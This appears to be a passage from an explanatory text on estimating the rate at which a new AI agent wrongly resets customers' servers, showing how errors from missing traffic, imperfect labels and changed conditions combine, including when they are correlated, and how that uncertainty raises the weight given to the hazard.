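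| Sources of error | Typical overall factor | Chance that the agent wrongly resets |
|---|---|---|
| All three, independent | 3.4 | 13% |
| No missing traffic | 3.2 | 11% |
| Perfect labels | 2.7 | 8% |
| Perfect labels and no missing traffic | 2.5 | 7% |
| Changes since the logs reduced from 2.5 to 1.5 | 2.5 | 6% |
| All three, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair | 5.3 | 20% |

The largest error accounts for 57% of the total variance, so the developer should work on it first. Reducing it from a factor of 2.5 to 1.5 would lower the total error at least as much as eliminating both of the others. In this example, a small staged release of the new agent would probably be a better use of effort than a more accurate detector. Counting more old sessions would help very little, because the sampling error from a count of ten hazards is about 32%, which raises the overall factor only from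 3.4 to 3.5.

The last row matters because the same customers can cause several errors at once. Suppose businesses with carelessly named servers refuse to share their logs. The count then misses their hazards, a detector tuned on other customers' logs overlooks their naming habits, and the new agent sells best to these businesses. All three errors make the estimate too low, and the typical overall error can approach 7.5. The developer can look for such causes by checking which customers each correction relies on.

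When the rate is uncertain, the developer should base the weight on the probability-weighted average of the plausible rates, which a few very high rates can raise a lot. If the true rate is equally likely to be above or below the estimate, with a typical factor of 3.4, the average is 2.1 times the estimate, so the hazard's weight should be about 0.0042 instead of 0.002. If the errors are correlated as in the last row, the average is four times the estimate.

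An upper limit on the rate removes most of this adjustment. If the developer has ruled out rates above 1 in 1,000, the average in the independent case falls to 1.25 times the estimate, and the weight falls to 0.0025.
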